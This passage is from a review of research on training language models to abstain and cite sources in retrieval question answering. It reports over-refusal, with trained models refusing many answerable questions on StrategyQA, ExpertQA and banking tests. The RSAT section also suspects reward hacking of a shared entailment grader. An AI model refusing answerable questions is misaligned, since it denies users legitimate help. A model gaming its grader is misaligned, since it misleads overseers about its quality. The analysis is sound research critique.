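The paper's headline figure, a 24% fall in abstention, is the average of the first two drops, 20 and 28 percentage points. Reinforcement learning itself had a much smaller effect, 1 or 2 points. AbstentionBench is therefore strong evidence about two particular reasoning models but only weak evidence that rewards for right answers caused the fall. The experiment by Shi and colleagues tests that cause more directly.

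The way the researchers ran the reasoning models may have added to the drop. They limited the models to about 4,000 tokens of reasoning, then prompted them for a final answer. For s1.1, they inserted the words "Final Answer:", which could discourage a refusal.

In one test, s1.1 was asked how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall, but the question left out the ladder's length and the speed of its base. The model's output mentioned the missing length several times, tried various lengths, and finally chose one of the multiple-choice options.

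### Ten updates on one payphone call

The ladder example suggests that a model can identify missing information and still answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models recognise internally when a problem has no solution but often don't state this. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) found that Qwen3 4B identified the missing information in its reasoning for nearly four in five unanswerable problems, but still gave an unsupported answer to 42.7% of these problems.

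Li and Gu tried to close the gap by training on a single problem. It asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call whose rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but omits the starting rate. The training works as follows:

1. The model writes 32 attempts at the problem with no instruction about refusing.
2. A frozen copy of the model, which has been told to abstain if the problem is unanswerable, reads each attempt and gives its own probabilities for every next token.
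3. An algorithm moves the model's probabilities towards those of the copy.

Nobody supplies an answer or labels the problem as unanswerable. After ten such updates, the researchers tested the model without the instruction on 744 new problems in maths, history and science, 404 of them unanswerable. The model succeeded on an unanswerable problem if it finished its reasoning and declined to answer.

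| Model | Unanswerable: before | With instruction only | After ten updates | Answerable: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 53.5% | 69.6% | 64.1% | 84.7% → 83.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.0% | 74.8% | 86.1% | 90.6% → 87.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.8% | 78.7% | 85.9% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

Before training, the 4B and 8B models failed on just over half of the unanswerable problems, and the 1.7B model on 46.5%. The two larger models kept their gains through the tenth update, but a developer working with a very small model would need to know when to stop training. The 1.7B model peaked at 80.4% overall after four updates, then fell to 73.1% after ten, slightly below its score with the instruction alone.

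The improvement depends on the missing fact. When Li and Gu restored the starting rate and trained the 4B model on the solvable version, its overall score was 66.1%, about the same as with no training. The improvement also depends on the problem chosen. Training on each of six other unanswerable problems gave overall scores of 66.7–83.9%, all below the payphone problem's 86.6%, so a developer who picked one at random might do worse.

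Training made the model more likely to act when it detected missing information, and unsupported answers after a correct diagnosis fell from 42.7% to 4.5%. The model's ability to detect missing information hardly changed. A simple classifier reading its internal activity could tell solvable problems from unanswerable ones almost equally well before and after training.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) more explicitly trains models to abstain when they detect that information is missing. The model must first state whether a problem is answerable, and stop reasoning if it isn't. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, rewarded 4B and 8B models for reasoning efficiently about whether a task contained all the necessary information.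 Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and reasoning became 44% shorter.

These experiments mostly use problems with a missing premise rather than questions about retrieved passages. Noticing that a payphone problem lacks a rate may be easier than noticing that five pages about the Forth Bridge never give its opening date.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Some studies changed the training, others compared separately released models, and others only changed how much a model thinks before it answers.

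| Comparison | What changed | Sources supplied? | Effect on right refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Training that rewards only right answers | No | Large fall |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, R1 Distill and s1.1 | Training on written reasoning | For a few datasets | Down 20 and 28 points |
| *DeclineCraft* | Thinking switched on | No | Down 14 points on average |
| *DeclineCraft* | Thinking switched on | Yes | Differed by model |
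| Miao and colleagues | Reasoning version instead of standard version | Yes | Up 18.1 points |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Longer thinking | Yes | No improvement |

*DeclineCraft* gives the clearest evidence about the effect of thinking itself, because it tested 13 models with their thinking modes on and off, using the same weights. Without retrieval, thinking significantly reduced correct refusals in eight models and increased them in none. With five retrieved passages, the effect varied by model, so the reductions found without retrieval may not apply to grounded question answering.

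Part of the fall without retrieval occurs because *DeclineCraft* counts a reply as a failure if it denies that the item in the question exists. One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives in *Minecraft*, but the item was newer than the search index. With thinking on, Qwen3 32B replied that the armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and so gave no protection. The benchmark treats this as a failure because the model could not know that the item didn't exist. Under a more lenient rule that accepts denials as refusals, the finding about thinking changes.

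The 18.1-point gain in EnterpriseRAG can't be attributed to thinking alone, because the reasoning and standard versions of Qwen3-235B also had different training. It also comes from a single pair of models, so it may not extend to other model families.

Reasoning for longer also has no consistent effect on refusal. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer on maths and science problems, its accuracy rose but its refusals stayed level or fell. OpenAI's o1 declined 63% of the unanswerable science questions at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

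## Can small models be trained to refuse and cite well?

With the right training, a small model can refuse and cite as well as a much larger general-purpose one, at least on questions similar to its training data. On questions less like that data, trained models often refuse too much. In one study, training raised the share of questions a 3-billion-parameter model correctly refused from 63% to 90%, but its false refusals also rose, from 10% to 28%.

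### Preference pairs made from typical errors

In 2024, Song and colleagues introduced a training method called Trust-Align alongside their Trust-Score. It targets five errors: inaccurate answers, missed refusals, false refusals, redundant citations and citations that don't support their sentence. The method uses DPO, so each training example needs a better and a worse reply to the same prompt. The researchers made these pairs in four steps:

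1. They chose about 10,000 questions from the training sets of three benchmarks, ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, and found five useful documents for each.
2. They combined useful and irrelevant documents in different ways to make about 70,000 prompts. Some prompts contain only documents that resemble the useful ones but lack the answer.
3. For answerable prompts, GPT-4 wrote the better reply by joining the known correct claims and their citations. For the others, the better reply was a standard refusal.
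4. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered the prompts and made at least one of the five errors about 41,000 times. The researchers kept roughly the worst half of these as the worse replies, which left 19,000 pairs.

The table shows results on ASQA, where the passages contain the answers to 64% of the questions. The "before" scores come from the same models prompted with two worked examples.

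| Model | Trust-Score, before → after | Citation score, before → after | Questions answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 22.8 → 54.8 | 0.4 → 52.4 | 29.9% → 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33.0 → 60.6 | 6.7 → 66.8 | 98.5% → 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.9 → 65.9 | 51.7 → 78.6 | 27.4% → 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.9 → 68.3 | 75.5 → 83.6 | 92.1% → 59.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.3 → 58.9 | 10.0 → 79.4 | 60.2% → 41.7% |
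| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.0 → 70.1 | 54.0 → 84.2 | 1.3% → 77.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.4 → 69.2 | 86.5 → 88.3 | 1.5% → 56.4% |

Training reduced the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen models from 40 points to 13.5, and the trained 3B model scored higher than the untrained 7B one. When Song and colleagues left out the refusal examples, both of the models they retrained answered every question. DPO beat supervised fine-tuning on Trust-Score in 26 of 27 comparisons, a more consistent advantage than it had in RefusalBench.

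The trained models did worse on ExpertQA, a set of questions from outside the training benchmarks. The passages held the answers to about 31% of these questions, judging by the score of a model that answered everything. The four trained Llama models answered only 7–20% of all the questions. Llama 3.2 3B answered 7.2%, so it must have refused at least three-quarters of the questions it could have answered. Its Trust-Score still rose from 41 to 49. Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher than GPT-4, at 54.9 against 54.7, although it refused nearly half of the answerable questions, and possibly more.

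### Three million questions for a very small model

In *OCC-RAG*, Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues (2026) trained even smaller models on far more data. They released models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, both based on versions of Qwen3 that had only been pre-trained. The training corpus has about 3.25 million questions, each with supporting passages, distractors and written reasoning.

Most of the questions (2.78 million) need only one paragraph to answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote ten short questions and answers for each Wikipedia paragraph, and software added similar paragraphs from linked pages as distractors.

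Another 427,000 questions require several facts to answer. The researchers first extracted a knowledge graph (a network of people, places and things linked by their relationships) from paragraphs in the training set of MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions. Software then chose a path through the graph, and gpt-oss-120b wrote a question that follows it. One question is which unit the main character of the series featuring Karen Hayes belongs to. The path leads from Hayes to the series *24*, then to Jack Bauer, then to the Counter Terrorist Unit. Because the path supplies the answer, the researchers did not need gpt-oss-120b to work it out.

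The remaining 43,000 questions, or 1.3% of the corpus, are labelled unanswerable. Savkin and colleagues removed some of the supporting passages from a question and had a small question-answering model try it again. If the new answer didn't match the original, they labelled the question unanswerable. Some of these labels may be wrong, because a small model can miss an answer that is still there. Training on wrong labels would teach a model to refuse questions that the remaining passages answer.

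Qwen3.5 27B wrote the reasoning for the smaller models to imitate. It analyses the question, notes what each numbered source contributes, combines the facts, marks the question as answerable or unanswerable, and gives the answer. Savkin and colleagues say the citations rest on literal quotes from the passages, but their published example partly paraphrases its sources, and none of their four filters compares the quotes with the passages. They also report no citation score, so it is unclear how well the models cite.

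The table compares the two models with general-purpose ones, with Qwen3 in thinking mode. MuSiQue-Un leaves out the supporting passages, so the model should refuse. ConFiQA alters facts in the passages and counts an answer as correct if it follows the altered text. The other three tests require a model to combine facts, which in TAT-QA come from financial tables and text.

| Model | Right refusals, MuSiQue-Un | ConFiQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | TAT-QA |
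|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC-RAG 0.6B | 86.9% | 79.9 | 36.6 | 57.6 | 75.0 |
| OCC-RAG 1.7B | 87.2% | 81.4 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 70.0% | 64.5 | 17.2 | 41.8 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 82.8% | 70.4 | 30.7 | 60.9 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 84.0% | 74.1 | 41.5 | 67.1 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 77.6 | 43.9 | 70.3 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.0% | 75.8 | 49.3 | 71.4 | 76.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.8% | 69.8 | 30.1 | 55.8 | 65.3 |

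Savkin and colleagues write that their OCC-RAG models match or exceed general-purpose models two to six times their size. This claim holds for refusals and for following altered passages, where even the 0.6B model beat Qwen3 4B. It holds less well for multi-step questions. The 0.6B model beat Qwen3 1.7B on MuSiQue but not on HotpotQA, and neither OCC-RAG model matched Qwen3 4B on either test.

Thinking mode alone raised Qwen3 0.6B's correct refusals from 6.3% to 70.0%. The new training raised them 81 percentage points above the model's standard mode, but only 17 points above thinking mode.

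The paper gives no false refusal rates, and the 63% of MuSiQue questions that the 0.6B model failed could include many false refusals. But the model can't simply have learned to refuse more, because it also correctly answered twice as many MuSiQue questions as Qwen3 0.6B.

### What better refusals cost

In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) do report false refusals. They tested models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and trained one of them, Llama 3.2 3B, with reinforcement learning. The training questions came from BeerQA, a set of multi-step questions about Wikipedia. Each question appeared with only its relevant documents, with those documents plus distractors, and with only distractors. In the last case, the correct reply was a fixed refusal code.

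Their method, RSRR, adds up four rewards:

- **Relevance:** A ranking model scores how relevant the model's written reasoning is to the question, then subtracts the score of the most relevant single document. This is positive only if the reasoning scores higher than every document, which should encourage the model to combine them.
- **General quality:** Another model scores the reply for qualities such as fluency and helpfulness. This score has a weight of 0.8.
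- **Correctness:** A right answer or right refusal earns φ points, and anything else loses φ points. The value of φ rises from 3 to 7 during training.
- **Format:** A reply in the required layout earns one point, and any other reply loses one.

A further penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its original version.

The correctness reward gives a false refusal the same score as a wrong answer, but it can still teach a model to refuse too often. If there is a 30% chance that the documents lack the answer and a 20% chance that the model would answer correctly, refusing has the higher expected reward, even though the question is probably answerable.

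Rajapakse and de Rijke report relative gains of 43.3% in correct refusals and 39.8% in robustness to distractors. Correct refusals rose from 62.7% to 90.3% on average, and accuracy with distractors rose from 40.0% to 53.5%. The second increase is about 34%, not the reported 39.8%.

The next table shows the changes on each test set.

| Test set | Right refusals | False refusals, relevant documents only | False refusals, with distractors |
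|---|---|---|---|
| BeerQA | 68.3% → 95.8% | 7.5% → 8.8% | 9.9% → 16.2% |
| BioASQ | 48.3% → 69.9% | 12.3% → 18.0% | 11.6% → 15.5% |
| PubMedQA | 72.3% → 96.2% | 10.8% → 31.6% | 29.2% → 27.8% |
| StrategyQA | 61.7% → 99.3% | 9.2% → 54.6% | 17.2% → 85.6% |
| Average | 62.7% → 90.3% | 9.9% → 28.2% | 17.0% → 36.3% |

On BeerQA, the source of the training questions, the model became much better at refusing, and its false refusals rose only slightly when it had just the relevant documents. On StrategyQA, it refused most questions, whether or not they were answerable. StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions often depend on steps the documents don't spell out, so a model trained to require evidence may reject a reasonable inference. The dataset has only 229 test questions, but the change is far too large to be due to chance.

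The relevance reward reduced false refusals. Without it, they averaged 35.9% with relevant documents and 46.9% with distractors. R-tuning also caused false refusals as a side effect.

Some training gives a better tradeoff between correct and false refusals. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) adapted a model with 3 billion active parameters to answer questions from specialist Greek documents. The adapted model made roughly 361 more correct refusals and 112 more false ones, and its false refusal rate rose from 0.4% to 3.4%. The paper still advises anyone who deploys the model to treat refusal as an unsolved problem.

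### Refusals at a bank

In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) trained Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to answer bank customers' questions. They have a commercial interest in the results, since they worked for Backbase and Kasisto, which supply software to banks, and more than 40 financial institutions use the model.

The training data include 17,795 real customer questions paired with passages that are on topic but lack the answer, with "I don't know" as the target reply. Katerenchuk and colleagues tried proportions of these examples from 10% to 30% and found that 22% worked best. Above 26%, the model refused too many answerable questions. Based on the published counts, the refusal examples make up 18% of all the training data. They equal 22% of the number of other examples, which may be how the researchers calculated the figure.

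The order of training mattered too. When the model learned from public data first and then from banking data, it refused 13.2% of the test questions. When it learned from everything at once, it refused 46.5%, and only 39% of those refusals were correct.

The main test has 258 questions from three financial institutions.

| Model | Questions refused | Citation quality (0–100) | Question-answering F1 | Answer quality (1–10) |
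|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, untrained | 4.3% | 80.2 | 0.964 | 5.70 |
| FinRAG-12B | 12.0% | 73.1 | 0.936 | 6.21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 70.8 | 0.900 | 5.72 |

Katerenchuk and colleagues call FinRAG's refusals calibrated and say that GPT-4.1 refuses too much. But they don't state how many of the 258 questions are unanswerable, so the refusal rates alone can't support either claim. In their comparison of training orders, only 56% of the best version's refusals (about 19 of 34) were correct, and the other 44% were refusals of questions the passages could answer.

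Training also lowered the citation quality score by 7 points. The paper's explanation is that the original Gemma cites many passages whether or not they are relevant, while FinRAG cites selectively. If so, the measure rewards irrelevant citations, and FinRAG's 2-point lead over GPT-4.1 is also weaker evidence that it cites better. GPT-4.1 judged citation quality and was also one of the models tested.

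Results from live use are more encouraging. At a large American credit union, the share of queries resolved without a human rose from 77.4% to 84.5% when FinRAG replaced an older model based on Mistral 7B, though resolved queries were not necessarily answered correctly. FinRAG costs about a tenth of a cent per query, compared with 2 to 5 cents for GPT-4.1.

### Training models to cite table cells

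Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *RSAT*, focus on citations instead of refusals. They trained six models to answer questions about tables in short steps, and to give the row and column of the cells that support each step. Training has two stages:

1. The model imitates 900 worked answers by Claude Opus 4.5. Software had checked that these answers were in the right format and cited cells that exist, but not that the cells supported the steps.
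2. The model writes eight answers to each of 500 new questions, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The score in the second stage is

R = A + 0.3V + 0.5S + 0.2B

where A measures the word overlap with the right answer and V is the share of cited cells that exist. S is the average probability, according to an entailment model, that the cited cells support each step. B rewards brief citation. It is 1 if a step cites three cells or fewer and falls to 0 at eight. An answer in the wrong format loses a point.

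Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy call S "faithfulness", but it measures citation correctness. The table shows S on test questions.

| Family and stage | 1–1.5B | 3B | 7–8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, after imitation | 0.149 | 0.213 | 0.234 |
| Qwen2.5, after both stages | 0.847 | 0.946 | 0.977 |
| Llama 3, after imitation | 0.192 | 0.269 | 0.288 |
| Llama 3, after both stages | 0.480 | 0.735 | 0.972 |

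Imitation taught the models to format citations correctly, but most of the cited cells did not support the steps. After the second stage, even the smallest model in each family scored higher than the largest had after imitation alone. Size still mattered among models with the same training. In the Llama family, the gap between the smallest and largest models grew from 0.10 to 0.49.

The same entailment model supplied the reward and graded the test, so the models may have learned to write whatever this grader accepts. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy argue against this by showing that without the S reward, S falls to 0.117 for the largest Qwen model and 0.031 for the largest Llama model. But S would also fall if the reward had been teaching the models to exploit the grader. Some models also ended up writing only one step per answer, which gives the grader fewer claims to reject. Having human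 readers check the answers would help settle the question, and the researchers say this should come next.

### Fixing citations without training

A developer could also have the model revise its answers without training it further. *Self-Refine Fails for Grounded RAG at Small Scale* (2026), a working paper from an anti-money-laundering research group at the Canadian bank Scotiabank, compared two ways of doing this with Qwen3 4B.

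In self-critique, the model writes a review of its draft and then a new version. A passage-overlap check instead uses software to calculate the share of each draft's content words that appear in the passages, and flags the 40% of drafts with the lowest shares. For each flagged draft, the model gets a fixed message that its answer seems to rely on memory and that it should reread the documents.

| Test set | Self-critique, change in citation precision | Passage-overlap check, change in citation precision |
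|---|---|---|
| ALCE, 5 mostly relevant passages | −9.4 points | +2.1 points (could be chance) |
| GaRAGe, 15 passages of mixed relevance | +2.4 points | +7.1 points |

Self-critique made answers 39% longer and added 1.7 citations on average. The criticism seems to have prompted the model to write more, and it added claims from memory. With only five good passages, most of the extra citations were unsupported.

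The overlap check may not have caused the improvement in citation precision. Drafts that it did not flag should have stayed the same, yet their citation precision on GaRAGe rose by 6.7 points, almost as much as the 7.6 points for flagged drafts. The paper concludes that the critique matters more than the threshold. That makes sense only if the model also rewrote the unflagged drafts. If it did, sending the fixed message every time might work just as well.

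In an extended version of the paper, Ngam (2026) replaced word overlap with a measure of how strongly each passage influenced the answer. Revision improved the flagged answers from Qwen3 4B but not those from Llama 3.2 3B. These tests covered only 24 and 21 answers, so they are weak evidence either way.

### Does training replace size?

To show that training can replace size, a study would need to test models on unfamiliar questions, give larger models the same training, and report false refusals. None of the main training studies does all three.

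| Study | Tests on unfamiliar questions? | Larger models with the same training? | False refusals reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | One set of four | Yes, up to 8B | Only as part of other scores |
| Savkin and colleagues | Some | No | No |
| Rajapakse and de Rijke | Three sets of four | No | Yes |
| Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy | No | Yes, up to 8B | Did not test refusal |
| Katerenchuk and colleagues | Few | No | Only for some versions |

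OCC-RAG's scores on MuSiQue and MuSiQue-Un are probably inflated, because its multi-step training questions came from MuSiQue's own training set. Its models were also trained on the prompt format used in testing, while the models they were compared with were not. TAT-QA is a better test of whether the skills transfer, since it covers finance and the training corpus came from Wikipedia. The 1.7B model had the highest score there, which suggests that it learned more than how to do well on one benchmark.

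Refusal can also transfer to new subjects. After Li and Gu trained Qwen3 4B on a single problem about a payphone, it declined 72.5% of unanswerable graduate-level science questions, nearly three times as many as before. However, these questions came without retrieved passages, which the model might have misread.

The comparison with models that lack this training matters most to a company choosing a model. A company with the data to train a 1.7B model can usually train an 8B one too. When researchers gave several sizes the same training, the larger models generally still did better, as with Trust-Align and RSAT. With TruthRL, the larger models were ahead only in correct answers.

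Results from general-purpose models support the same conclusion. Among the 27 models in *DeclineCraft*, larger ones answered more questions correctly, but size was not significantly associated with how often they refused when they should. Small models therefore trail larger ones less at refusing than at answering hard questions whose answers are in the passages.
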